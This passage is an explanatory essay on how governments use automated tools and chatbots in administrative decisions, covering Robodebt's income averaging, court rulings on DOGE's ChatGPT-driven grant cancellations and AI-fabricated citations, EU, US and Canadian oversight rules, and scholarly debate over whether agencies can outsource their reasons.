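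An annual income total doesn't show when someone earned the money, so averaging it over the year can produce a false debt even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income for those fortnights, but the system averages her annual income to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the system calculates that she should have received only A$200 a fortnight. It then issues a debt of A$400 for each fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

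Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, while the automated scheme eventually handled as many as 20,000 a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not establish that one recipient, Deanna Amato, owed a debt. The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of that. It refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

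A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. Members of the appeals tribunal had also rejected debts based on averages, but the government neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme. The officials responsible could not blame an opaque machine, because the method was simple division by 26. They would have had the same duty to inquire if a neural network had done the calculation.

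### Rulings on chatbots in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026) explains in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* how two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, chose which grants to cancel. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before.

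The endowment's staff had already rated grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). To find more, one of the officials gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked it to say in less than 120 characters whether the grant related "at all to DEI". He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house and an archive of Boston Pops concerts.

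The officials never read the grant applications. Reading about 1,160 applications at half an hour each would have taken two people roughly seven weeks, and the officials finished in three. But they could have asked the experts at the endowment who had already assessed the applications. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on the list. He asked DOGE to spare some grants, but the two officials refused and sent the termination letters under his name.

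McMahon held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, because Congress had given power over the endowment's funding to its chair. She also held that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", since officials had selected it, written the prompt and adopted its answers without meaningful review. The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them, according to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*.

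The ruling doesn't prohibit agencies from using chatbots to sort grants. These cancellations would have been unlawful even if the tool had identified DEI projects perfectly, because the officials had no authority and were punishing a viewpoint. The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were also arbitrary and capricious, so the case doesn't settle how thoroughly an authorised official must check a chatbot's answers when using them for a lawful purpose.

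In an Indian case that deals with that question more directly, a tax officer assessed the income of a company called KMG Wires at 279 million rupees, according to Tax Heal's *Use of AI to Issue Income Tax Notice* (2025). He rejected some of its purchases on the ground that the supplier had not replied to a notice, but the supplier had sent a detailed reply with documents confirming the sale, according to the case summary in *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC*. The officer also relied on court decisions that did not exist.

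The Bombay High Court quashed the assessment in October 2025 and sent the case back to the officer. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* reports that the court told officials with judicial functions to verify AI-generated information before using it. The officer would have denied the company a fair hearing even if all the precedents had been real, because he ignored evidence that answered his main objection.

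A US federal judge found in 2026 that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes the false citations to AI. When the law requires a department to support a policy with evidence, a study that doesn't exist can't meet that requirement, whether a chatbot or an employee invented it.

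### The written rules in Europe, the United States and Canada

Governments have also written rules specifically for AI. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has required organisations that use AI to take steps towards adequate "AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

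The Act sets much more detailed duties for high-risk systems. Public bodies that use these systems must follow the instructions, monitor the results and keep logs. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and override an output. For some face-recognition uses, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

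These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. A benefits agency that waits for these dates can still lose in court for failing to hear a claimant or give reasons.

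In the United States, OMB memo M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. Agencies must test a tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. They must stop using a tool that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. An earlier memo also required agencies to notify people harmed by decisions that AI influenced, but M-25-21 dropped this requirement. People who don't know that AI played a part will find it harder to appeal.

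Canada's directive on automated decision-making covers systems that make or support federal decisions about people or businesses. Departments must complete and publish an impact assessment, tell people about the automation in advance, and explain the decision afterwards. At the two highest impact levels, a person must make the final decision. The government updated the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems meet the new requirements.

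| | EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | US memo M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must know | The system's abilities and limits, and the danger of automation bias | How to interpret the output and manage its risks | How the system works well enough to review and explain its decisions |
| What the agency must do first | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Test the tool and assess its impact | Publish an impact assessment and test for bias |
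| What the affected person gets | Notice, and an explanation of the system's role | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision |
| Would it cover Robodebt's arithmetic? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness in rules that apply only to AI. The European and American definitions of AI leave out systems that only follow rules written by people, so a government could repeat Robodebt without the AI rules applying. Canada's directive avoids this by regulating automated decisions, however simple the program.

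All three sets of rules rely heavily on agencies to check themselves, and there is little independent evidence of compliance. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their AI inventories, which suggests that self-reporting needs outside checks. Canada's first public register of government AI listed more than 400 systems in 2025, while departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. Departments may not have broken the rules, since many of the listed systems make no decisions about anyone, but someone outside the departments should check.

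### Can a government outsource its reasons?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* that the US environmental regulator could not lawfully change its ozone limit on a chatbot's advice alone. He compares chatbots to overconfident taxi drivers. If asked, ChatGPT may recommend cutting the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion and give plausible arguments, but officials would still have to examine the health evidence, compare alternative limits and explain their choice.

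Coglianese's argument depends on whether anyone can validate the tool for the task. An agency can compare a tool's answers with known results if the tool does the same job thousands of times, such as sorting forms, but it can't do this for a national ozone limit, because it sets only one. He gives the example of DOGE staff who asked a language model which veterans' health service contracts did not directly support patient care. The model picked out contracts for important safety equipment, and the employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend acting on its answers.

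However, Coglianese also thinks that an agency would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it refused a tool that had proved better than its staff. This is a useful challenge to rules that treat human judgement as the safe default. Courts may not go that far, since they usually leave agencies some freedom to choose their methods. But an agency that ignores a proven way to find children in danger should at least have to explain why.

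Cofone argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI can make this harder. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale 2025) focuses on chatbots that can simulate reasoning. The humanities case shows the danger, since ChatGPT produced a short reason for nearly anything the officials wanted to cancel. Requiring officials to give reasons does less to make them think about a case if a chatbot writes the reasons.

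Caputo (2026) is more hopeful in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He argues that government has needed more and more expertise since the nineteenth century, which has made its decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to understand. Courts responded by demanding fuller records and explanations, which have become so long that they are hard to understand too. A recent change to one US air pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction. Reading the comments at two minutes each would take one person about 13 working years.

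AI could help outsiders examine such a decision by translating technical passages and finding the assumptions behind it. Caputo proposes three legal changes to accompany this use of AI. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to a system would require a new legal process if it effectively changed the rule the system applies. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had properly audited its AI, rather than on the agency's expertise.

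The humanities case shows why the dossier is a good idea. The government first gave the court only 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of generative AI. It produced about 3,700 more, including evidence of the ChatGPT prompt, only after a court order. A dossier would have put the prompt in the record from the start, and any reader would have noticed that it did not define DEI.

It is less clear that courts should defer to audits. An audit might show that a benefits tool is right in 98 per cent of 100,000 cases. That is strong evidence for using the tool, but 2,000 people would still have received a wrong decision. Each of them needs to know what the agency believes about their case to correct it. Agencies could also use AI to write longer and more persuasive records, and outsiders would then need AI to review them.

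Defenders of AI can fairly reply that officials often give poor reasons too. They copy standard paragraphs, and some justify a decision after making it for other reasons. If a tool helps a court notice that an agency has used the same paragraph in 900 refusals, it makes the agency more accountable. But the agency must still explain each refusal. A caseworker can use a score to choose which file to open and a chatbot to find the relevant page. She can then tell the family that she stopped its payments because the employer confirmed wages the family had not declared. If she has only the score, she can't honestly give that reason, even if the tool has had an excellent audit.
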